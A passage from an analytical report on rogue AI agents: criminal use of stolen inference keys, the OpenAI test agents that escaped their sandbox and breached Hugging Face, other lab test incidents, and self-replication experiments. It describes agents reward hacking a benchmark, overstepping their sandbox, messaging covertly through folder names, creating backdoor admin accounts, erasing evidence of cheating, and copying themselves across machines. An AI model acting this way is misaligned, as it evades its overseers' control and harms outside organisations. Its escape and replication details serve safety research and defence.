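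Some stolen access comes from people's own computers. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* studied the sale of API keys and session tokens, the strings that keep a user logged in to a website. Malware collects them from infected machines, and criminals sell them in bundles. The AI provider checks the password and second login factor when the real user logs in, so a thief who has the session token can often get in without either.

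Attempts to break into AI software are also becoming more common. Clubic reports that MadPot recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third. Half of new AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years ago. One attacker may make thousands of attempts, so the number of attackers may not have grown ninefold.

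Buyers and thieves have begun to use this access for agents as well as ordinary chat. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers ran offensive agents on exposed AI servers against live third-party targets, without the server owners' knowledge. In the case Clark described, by contrast, all the targets were practice machines. Zenity sells protection against such attacks and found these with its own decoys, so its report is not evidence of how common they are.

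### What a model provider can still do

A provider can act against a whole operation as well as cancel a stolen key. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a criminal who was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic could do this without access to any victim's network because the criminal's agent depended on a model that Anthropic ran. But the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in the previous month, so the intervention came too late for many of them.

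Noticing the theft is still the harder part, as it was at METR. A stolen key may suddenly be used to request models that its owner never uses, or to make an unusual number of requests, but neither sign is conclusive. Unlike a bank looking for stolen cards, a provider can also examine the requests themselves. For example, a company that has always used its key for customer service has no obvious reason to start scanning other people's networks.

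Some restrictions on a key work even if nobody notices that it was stolen. An owner can give the key an expiry date and a spending limit, or have the provider accept it only from the owner's internet addresses. The ARTEX operators whom Amazon observed told their agents to send all outgoing traffic through proxies (intermediate machines that hide where a request comes from). Proxies make a suspicious address harder to recognise, but a provider that accepts only the owner's addresses would still reject the request. An agent could get around this restriction by sending its requests from inside the victim's network, as the agents in Google's case could have done.

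Columbus Post describes an attack in which such limits were missing. Attackers using ARTEX obtained a token for a customer's account at Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites. The token worked from any address and had no rate limit, and the attackers made about 400 requests for database copies within an hour. Cloudflare did not confirm whether they obtained any data.

A provider's model can also refuse a request because of its content, which matters for the common-cause argument because such refusals don't depend on who registered the account. A request to break into a hospital is equally objectionable with a stolen key, a criminal's own key or no key. But the same request may come from a tester the hospital has hired, and attackers using ARTEX present their work as authorized testing. They can also choose a model that refuses less, as the popularity of DeepSeek's Flash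 models suggests. Even a stricter model doesn't seem to rule out abuse, since CrowdStrike found that the attackers of South Korean financial institutions had used Claude alongside ARTEX.

### Why a pool of keys weakens account bans

When a provider bans a stolen account, the customer who owns it loses service, while the criminal loses only the remaining use of it and switches to another key. If the criminal had opened the account themselves, they would also lose whatever they used to open it, such as a payment card or a false identity.

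A pool of keys also protects a thief against chance discoveries. If each key has a 50 per cent chance of being cancelled on any given day, and the cancellations are independent, a thief with one key has a one in two chance of losing all access that day, while a thief with ten has a one in 1,024 chance. Cancelling keys at a rate that would quickly stop the first thief would therefore barely interrupt the second, as long as new keys keep arriving.

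This calculation is weak because it assumes that the keys are lost independently. Agents in the same campaign work from similar instructions, use the same tools and probably share some proxies. A provider that recognises the pattern in one account can search for it in others and cancel all the keys together. The attacker is therefore exposed to common-cause failure too, and the chance of losing ten keys in one day depends mostly on whether the provider notices the pattern.

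Spreading the keys over several providers makes this harder, and a single stolen gateway may supply keys for several of them. Each provider then sees only part of the campaign, and when one acts, the agents can switch to the others. Providers would have to share what they find in enough detail for each to recognise the same agents. The records Amazon captured contained the agents' instructions, which is the kind of detail they would need.

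An agent that relies on outside inference must keep requesting it, however many keys it has. If each step needs at least one call to a model, the agent that Symantec captured would have had to make up to 100,000 calls, and the company answering them could have refused any one. An agent that runs downloaded weights on a seized machine doesn't depend on an outside provider, but none of the ARTEX cases required running a model this way. The operators seem to have found outside inference cheap and easy enough to obtain.

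### When the operator owns the server

In an attack on Thailand's finance ministry, the operator ran the agent on their own server rather than in a stolen account. An AI provider may still have been able to intervene, because the agent's model may have run somewhere else. Most ARTEX operators also have their own control panels, but the models they use run elsewhere.

Whether any provider could reach the agent in the Thai case therefore depends on which model answered its requests and who was running that model. The model's name may not be enough to identify who ran it. DeepSeek, for example, publishes the weights of its models, so a request to a DeepSeek model may go to DeepSeek, to another company that offers the same model, or to the operator's own machine. Until someone establishes who ran the model, the Thai attack should not count as an example of an agent beyond any provider's reach.

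Even an operator with private hardware usually depends on another company. A hosting company can switch off a rented server, as Alibaba could have done with the servers where attackers ran AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX. An operator who owns the building and the machines still needs an internet provider. These companies could stop the agent even if they couldn't read its requests, but they probably wouldn't know to do so without a complaint or a court order.

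### What this means for rogue agents

People set the objectives in every one of these campaigns whose origin is known. They also obtained ARTEX, found somewhere to run it and connected it to a model. The agents then did much of the remaining work themselves. In the campaign that Amazon found, this included obtaining more inference.

A rogue agent would depend more on theft than these agents did. A criminal who loses every stolen key can pay a few hundred dollars and carry on. An agent with no operator, no money and no model of its own would have to find another working key before its last one failed, because it could not search for keys without inference. It would therefore need a pool of keys, and a provider that cancelled them all at once would stop the agent unless a person restarted it.

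An agent could also keep running after the police arrest its operator or the operator loses interest, if it still has permission to continue and a pool of stolen keys to run on. It would be pursuing its operator's goal with nobody supervising it. At the pace of the intruder on AWS's decoy, 100,000 steps would take a little over nine days. During that time, revoking the keys or shutting down the server would still stop the agent, but the police could not end the attack by persuading the operator to stop.

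## AI agents under test that broke into outside systems

People chose the targets in the ARTEX campaigns, but nobody told the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to attack it. OpenAI was testing those agents on its own servers, where they were supposed to have no internet access. They were therefore rogue agents. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside investigators have all published reports on the break-in, so it is much better documented than the criminal cases.

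### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in its own isolated container. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

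OpenAI's network controls stopped the containers from connecting directly to the internet. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store, a server that fetches software from outside and keeps copies. The controls allowed the store to connect to outside addresses. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and used it to pass their own requests to the internet.

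The agents also used the store to communicate, by creating folders and writing messages to one another in the folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts for METR. They found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used this improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

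The package store was an awkward route to the internet, so the agents looked for somewhere better to work from. A customer of Modal, which rents out computing, had put a security-testing application online without a login. The agents took over the application's container, which let them run programs and send requests that the store could not handle. Modal says its own platform remained secure. Vetting customers at Modal would not have prevented the takeover, since the customer was legitimate. The agents also found account credentials in a public archive and used them to store files in somebody's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.

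The agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that other people had exposed. One agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Agents then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials and, later, run the agents' commands. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

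OpenAI's report supplies most of the times below. Wijk and colleagues give the time at which many runs ended.

| July 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in the Modal customer's container |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face tokens |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server reveals internal data |
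| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents' runs end at the same time |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents connect the Modal container to Hugging Face's private network |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about OpenAI's own network |
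| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

The companies' timelines don't fully match. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's account, the agents ran their first recovered administrator-level command on an outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July, more than four hours before the first code execution that OpenAI confirmed there. Each company reconstructed events from its own evidence, and the difference has no bearing on how the attack ended.

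### What Hugging Face recovered

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs the agents had left on an outside machine, then matched them with its own records.

The count covers the whole campaign, including the preparations. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 28 per cent of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production systems. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions. The count excludes whatever Hugging Face could not recover and most of what the agents did inside OpenAI.

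The agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. It collected the commands from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there, so the traffic went to a service that the servers had ordinary reasons to contact. Agents also put encrypted pieces of a private file in a public dataset. Agents left stolen credentials and attack files in the account at the unnamed company. In one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, an agent proposed a change that triggered an automated test, which ran the agent's code. The change never became part of Hugging Face's software.

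### How Hugging Face removed the agents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that several signals together revealed the break-in. The company fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. It also contacted Modal to get the agents shut out of the customer's container.

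In the transcripts, one agent found that its Hugging Face token had stopped working and reported this on the message board. Another received an error, took it to mean the service was overloaded, and waited for it to recover. Revocation worked on these agents even though Hugging Face did not know whose they were.

It did not work quickly enough to prevent the theft. About 58 hours passed between the first leak from a production server and the last recovered action. The agents took less than 13 of those hours to go from running code on one server to controlling machines in several groups. Most of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response somewhat.

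Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack by giving the logs to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

### Where the models ran

Every agent in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI hosted. The machines at Hugging Face and Modal carried out commands and relayed traffic, but no model ran on them. OpenAI could therefore have switched the agents off at any point without anyone else's help.

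OpenAI could have shut the agents off at any point during the attack, but it didn't know the attack was happening. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, nearly 12 days later. By then Hugging Face's own defences had ended the intrusion and kept the agents out for six days.

Many runs ended together at about 01:30 on 12 July, which was close to an accidental test of the switch. This stopped most of the agents, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers don't know why the runs ended but think an outside process probably killed them. The attack slowed, and activity on the message board fell sharply. But the agents that were still running connected to Hugging Face's private network 21 hours later and copied its source code that night.

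OpenAI had earlier opportunities to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the package store. OpenAI took the store offline and rebuilt it after finding that agents had gained administrator rights there. Tests resumed on 7 July. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 that day, and agents were on the internet again three hours later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

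OpenAI now runs a system that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened. An alert is also useful only if the person who receives it stops the test, and the staff who responded to an alert on 27 June let the test continue.

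### Problems with the off switch

OpenAI stopped the first runs five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's credential stores, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool, and gained administrator control over a group of its machines. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to prevent a shutdown, but shutting agents down depends on the developer controlling its own servers, and these agents were taking over some of OpenAI's.

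OpenAI also had to find every copy of the model. It blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the research model itself. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had overlooked because hardly anyone was using it.

Stopping an agent leaves its stolen access in place. The agents that attacked OpenAI's network on 19 July, some of which ran on a different internal model, found a signing key and forging tools that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used these to make themselves administrators again, which would have worked even if the earlier agents were no longer running. OpenAI therefore also removed 22 administrator accounts, shut down 311 areas of the store that agents had used for messages, and started rebuilding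 the affected systems.

### How long nobody knew whose agents they were

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards, so it did not know whether any provider could stop the agents. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police.

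OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of its data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection on 20 July. While investigating the alert about its own network, OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials in the agents' storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package store. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible.

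Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were until then, nine days after the first leak from its servers and a week after it cut the agents off. The public found out a day later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives the delay as five days because it counts from Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's announcement.

### Whether an agent identifier would have helped

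Proposed registries would provide an identifier linking each agent to OpenAI, but this could have helped only if the identifier had reached Hugging Face, which it probably wouldn't have for most of the attack. The agents used other people's tokens and sent much of their traffic through the Modal container and various public web services, so Hugging Face would have seen the identity of a user or an intermediary. If agents are supposed to attach the identifier themselves, they can also leave it off. OpenAI also had little reason to give web credentials to agents it meant to keep off the web.

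A mark that OpenAI's network added to all outgoing traffic would be harder for an agent to avoid. Hugging Face already had something similar on 10 July, when it recognized that some of the agents' requests came from an OpenAI server and rejected them as automated traffic. If those requests had carried a clear label and a contact for reporting problems, Hugging Face could in principle have alerted OpenAI before the break-in. But a large website constantly rejects automated requests and has no reason to follow up each one.

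A call to OpenAI on 13 July is more plausible, since Hugging Face was by then investigating a serious attack and would have followed up any label it found. A criminal who had hijacked an OpenAI server would have produced the same label, but OpenAI would have wanted to know about that too. The call would have come too late to shorten the intrusion, but it could have led OpenAI to stop its tests up to six days earlier, before the agents took over more of OpenAI's network.

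The two companies might have saved much of that time even without an identifier. Once they compared the credentials, the hostname and the storage account, they made the connection within a day. If Hugging Face had privately sent those details to the main AI developers on 13 July, each developer could have searched its own logs for them. This would have worked only because the agents' developer had logs and was willing to search them, whereas a criminal operator would not have replied.

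### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to pass the test by cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing it as intended. The 898 exercises include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among these 198.

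OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to the research model's training. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common during one of the model's training runs.

The accounts differ somewhat on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string that proves success in any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the string. They hoped that records at Hugging Face would help them fool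 this check. The second explanation seems more convincing, because agents that could already generate the strings had little reason to steal solutions. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings, without attacking Hugging Face.

The agents created spare administrator accounts, kept copies of files elsewhere and set up ways to return to machines they had entered. These steps could look like attempts to survive, but all of them were useful for cheating on the test, and other behaviour is hard to explain by a wish to keep running. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, because the results would help other agents. Others left scripts that would report on the scorer after the agents had been shut down. A few tried to reset their own containers to erase evidence of cheating, although a reset would also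 have erased part of their memory.

An engineer at Hugging Face who helped write its technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. But a lack of destructive intent doesn't make the agents harmless. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway to help the others.

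The evidence about the agents' motives is limited. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them, and they warn that the model, which had taken part in the attack, may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the researchers say they noted any important removals. They did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

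### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 was responsible for a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. As at OpenAI, the models were working on tests, which gives no reason to think they were trying to survive.

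Anthropic could stop Mythos 5, but doing so would not stop the package, which is ordinary software that runs wherever someone installs it. PyPI can remove a package to prevent further downloads, but the owners of machines that have already run it have to clean those machines themselves and replace any credentials it could have read.

An identifier would have been more useful here than at Hugging Face, at least if PyPI had required one for uploads. PyPI could then have told Anthropic as soon as anyone reported the package. The identifier would not have helped the owners of the 15 systems notice the package, since they would have seen only the software and the name of the account that published it.

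### The ROME agent

Researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained ROME, a model designed to carry out tasks with software tools. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how an agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address during training. This type of connection can let someone outside send commands to the server. The researchers also found that GPUs they had provided for training were mining cryptocurrency, though no prompt included instructions to do this or to open the connection.

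The researchers do not report that the model copied itself anywhere, that anyone received the coins, or that the agent had a use for them. Stories of an AI that escaped and began earning its own money therefore go well beyond what they reported. They describe the behaviour as a side effect of letting an agent use tools freely while training rewarded it for completing tasks. The agent was running on its developers' own cloud servers, so the developers could stop it at any time.

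Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, much as GuardDuty had in the criminal campaign of November 2025. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across training runs, so they compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with their own agent's tool use.

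## Experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines

ROME and the agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents ran on models that their developers controlled, so each developer could switch its agents off once it understood what they were doing. If a model installed a working copy of itself on somebody else's computer, its developer would not be able to switch that copy off. Three groups tested in 2026 how close current models are to doing this. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems, published its results in May, followed by a team led from the University of Toronto in June and Anthropic in October.

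The main earlier measurement is AISI's RepliBench, from 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks, each testing one part of self-copying. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat yet but could already do many of the parts and were improving rapidly. The models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI also cautioned that a model that passed every part separately might still fail at the whole process, which the 2026 experiments tested.

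### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues at Palisade placed an agent in one container and a deliberately vulnerable web application in another. The agent had to break into the second container, take full control of it, copy over a model and the software an agent needs, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request. In earlier experiments of this kind, researchers had given the model access to the other machine from the start.

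The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model | Runs | Refused | Took full control | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 34 | 29 | 12 |
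| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates, which are 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, 33 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, and 19 per cent for Qwen3.5-122B. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rates to 72 per cent for Opus 4.6, 15 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 27 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B. The higher figures better indicate what a determined operator could achieve, because such a person would reword the request until the model agreed.

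For most of the models, breaking into the target was easier than producing a working copy. Opus 4 took full control of the target every time but produced only two working copies. Qwen3.6-27B was an exception, as it failed to take control in 20 of the 48 runs in which it tried but nearly always transferred the weights once it had control.

Air and colleagues split the work for the Qwen models between one agent that broke in and another that installed the model. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 30 runs, but in 18 of them the installing agent either never started or never found the model's files. The researchers blame most of the failures after the handover on transfers that timed out and agents that filled their context windows. If they are right, improving the software around the model could raise the success rate without a better model.

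Casanova-Mazet, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considers the trend the most important finding, since the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. The rise is steep, but it was measured on a single, easy target that even the oldest Claude model tested could break into. The models mostly got better at moving large files and getting server software running. Paying customers want these abilities too, so developers are unlikely to withhold them.

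The 81 per cent also applies to only one generation. When Opus 4.6 succeeds, the new machine runs Qwen3.5-122B, so the next break-in would depend on Qwen's skill.

### Chains of copies

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. In containers, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, again without refusals. Each step had a different target with a different weakness, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse.

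The researchers also ran a chain of self-copying across four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server and did not intervene again. The model broke into the American server and installed a copy of itself there, and successive copies did the same in Finland and India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, about 54 minutes each. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy could still continue.

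This is one successful chain, and Air and colleagues give no success rate for such chains. If each of the three steps had a 33 per cent chance of success, the same model's rate in the containers, about one chain in 27 would succeed.

However, a population of agents can grow even if most chains fail, as long as each copy makes more than one further copy on average before somebody removes it. At a 33 per cent success rate, a copy has to try a little over three targets to do that, and at 6 per cent, about 17. The experiment gave each copy one target and its address, so it did not measure how many targets a copy would find by itself.

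### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues, the Toronto team, made their worm look for its own targets. They built an isolated network of 33 machines (servers, workstations and small connected devices) with weaknesses common in company networks, and ran the worm 15 times for a week each. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, or 62 per cent of the network. The copies formed chains of about five generations on average, and seven at most.

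On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities and gained elevated access to 23.1 machines. Guan and colleagues describe this as exploiting 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 of its 33 machines is 70 per cent. Their figure seems to be the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited.

Across the whole network, the worm gained a new machine about every eight hours, far more slowly than the chain of rented servers grew, presumably in part because of the time it spent searching. Palisade's agents also needed a powerful GPU in every machine they took, while the worm's copies on weaker devices could use the model on another machine. An attacker could therefore reach a company's printers and cameras from a few machines with powerful GPUs.

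The model was small enough to run on a single GPU. Guan and colleagues report that such models, on their own, lose track of passwords they have found and which machine they are connected to, and retry attacks that have already failed. The researchers compensated with surrounding software that divides an attack into phases, queries the model several times before each decision, stores discoveries outside the model's limited memory, and supplies technical reference material when the model needs it.

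They argue that small models reason well enough for this work but know too little. If so, tests that give a small model only basic tools will understate what a skilled attacker could do with it. This applies to Palisade's results, since the Qwen models it tested used general-purpose software that anyone can download.

The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended, by reading the published advisories during the run. Older worms carry a fixed list of attacks, so owners who patch those flaws are safe from them. Patching a flaw still stops this worm from using it, but owners have to patch every flaw soon after it is announced, including flaws that no worm has used before.

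Guan and colleagues planted the weaknesses, so the 62 per cent is not an estimate for a real company, where some machines would have no weakness the worm could use. They gave the worm no means of hiding, which made it easier to detect than a criminal's version would be. They also withheld parts of the method for safety reasons, which was the right decision but makes the results harder for others to check.

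### Fifteen television boxes

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year an AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a group of compromised machines under common control. Sceptics answered that such models would be too big to move around and could not find enough computing power, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic, address this objection in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggesting that small models may be months away from spreading across cheap household devices.

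The researchers tested parts of the process separately. In one test, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B had to get inference running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists several of the types, including a small Nvidia board but also Macs, a gaming PC and data-centre chips from Google and AMD. The result is therefore mainly evidence that the model can adapt to different hardware, and weaker evidence that it can run on low-powered devices.

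The test of weak devices used 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box can hold Gemma4-26B, a model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers split it across the 15 boxes, a technique known as sharding. Together, they produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

At 0.39 tokens per second, an agent that writes 1,000 tokens to plan and carry out a step would need about 43 minutes per step. The intruder on AWS's decoy performed 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. If each action took 1,000 tokens, the boxes would need almost three days for the same work, not counting the time the model needs to process what it reads.

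Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the machines, installing Qwen3.5-9B on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours and installing Gemma4-26B would take 71 to 150 hours.

In a separate test, the agent tried to copy itself from machine to machine across eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The devices had an access point that required no login, so the agent didn't have to overcome any real security. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to analyse the July attack, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

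GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not run on the devices it was taking over. It ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on each device. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. Switching off that server would therefore have ended the spread, just as OpenAI could have ended the attack on Hugging Face.

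Tom's Hardware rightly concludes from this that the models small enough to run on cheap devices can't yet do the whole job. Zhou and Freeman expect that to change soon, projecting that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many general tests of AI models, so it assumes that skill at replication rises with general ability. That seems reasonable, and Qwen3.6-27B could already copy itself between GPU servers in Palisade's tests. But a more capable model of the same size would run no faster on a television box. If small models become capable enough by the projected date, an agent on 15 boxes would make better decisions but still take 43 minutes to make each one.

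### What two million boxes would add up to

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to double in number every few days. Tom's Hardware calculates that taking over two million devices, about as many as the Kimwolf botnet had at its peak, would require around 6,300 years of agents' work in total. The agents would work at the same time, however, and every new copy would join in. If each group of 15 boxes set up another group every 150 hours, one group would become more than 130,000 groups, or almost two million boxes, after 17 doublings, which would take about three and a half months.

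This is a best case for the agent, because it assumes that no installation fails, new victims never run out and nobody cleans an infected machine. If the number of infected machines doubled once a week or less, owners and internet providers would have a long time to react. The history of botnets can help show whether they could clean machines faster than new ones were infected.

Even the finished botnet would have little computing power for its size. Anthropic estimates that two million boxes would provide as much inference as about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU. Those GPUs would fit into five servers, so each server would match about 400,000 boxes. The boxes may provide even less, because the 15 in the experiment were on the same local network. Few homes have 15 television boxes, and a model split across several homes would have to wait for data to travel between them over the internet.

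An agent that needs computing power would therefore do much better to steal one cloud account with access to GPU servers than to take over television boxes. The boxes are attractive because hardly anyone looks after them, and one may run for years in a home where nobody knows it is a computer. A GPU server is expensive, so its owner is more likely to notice that it is busy, and if it is rented, the hosting company can switch it off.

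Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The criticism is fair about the more dramatic headlines, but Anthropic wrote in the post's summary that replication on these devices would be slow and that small models still make mistakes when they attempt the whole process.

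### Whether these agents are really worms

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms for more than 20 years, makes a more technical criticism in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. He co-wrote a study, cited by Anthropic, of Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that disrupted much of the internet in 2016. A conventional worm puts a full copy of itself on every machine, and each copy then acts independently. With sharding, each device holds only a piece of the model. Bailey calls the term self-replicating "somewhat of a misnomer" and thinks a real AI botnet would work more like a dropper, malware that gets onto a device and installs other code. In this case, that code would be a small coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

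On the Toronto network, every GPU machine held the whole model and could carry on without the others. A model split across several machines, with no spare copies of its pieces, stops as soon as one machine drops out. If each of 15 machines has a 95 per cent chance of staying available through a given day, and they fail independently, all 15 last the day only 46 per cent of the time. An attacker could keep spare copies of each piece, but would then need more machines to run the same slow model.

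Bailey also thinks the claim of novelty goes too far. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new type, and an AI could take over that work. He expects this to change the economics of attack and defence without producing new kinds of attack. He doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated even this "in a compelling way", because the exploit in the emulated network was trivial. That criticism of the network test is fair, but the hardware test, in which a model set itself up on eight types of machine, is better evidence that an AI could do the adapting, although the researchers had already given it access to those machines.

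If Bailey is right about droppers, most machines in an AI botnet would hold no model. The coordination tool could handle routine work and query a model elsewhere only for unfamiliar situations. This would be much faster than running everything on television boxes, but the botnet would depend on the few machines with a model, and defenders would want to find those.

### What the tests made easier

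Few vulnerable machines have a suitable GPU, which could slow an agent down a great deal. If one vulnerable server in 1,000 had such a GPU and a model succeeded on a third of those, an agent would have to examine about 3,000 vulnerable servers for every copy it made. Searching on that scale takes time and attracts attention, and none of the three experiments tested a search that large.

The size of the weights is another obstacle. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit a second, which is normal in a data centre, but about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent avoided the upload, without anyone suggesting it, by having the new machine download the weights from Hugging Face. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

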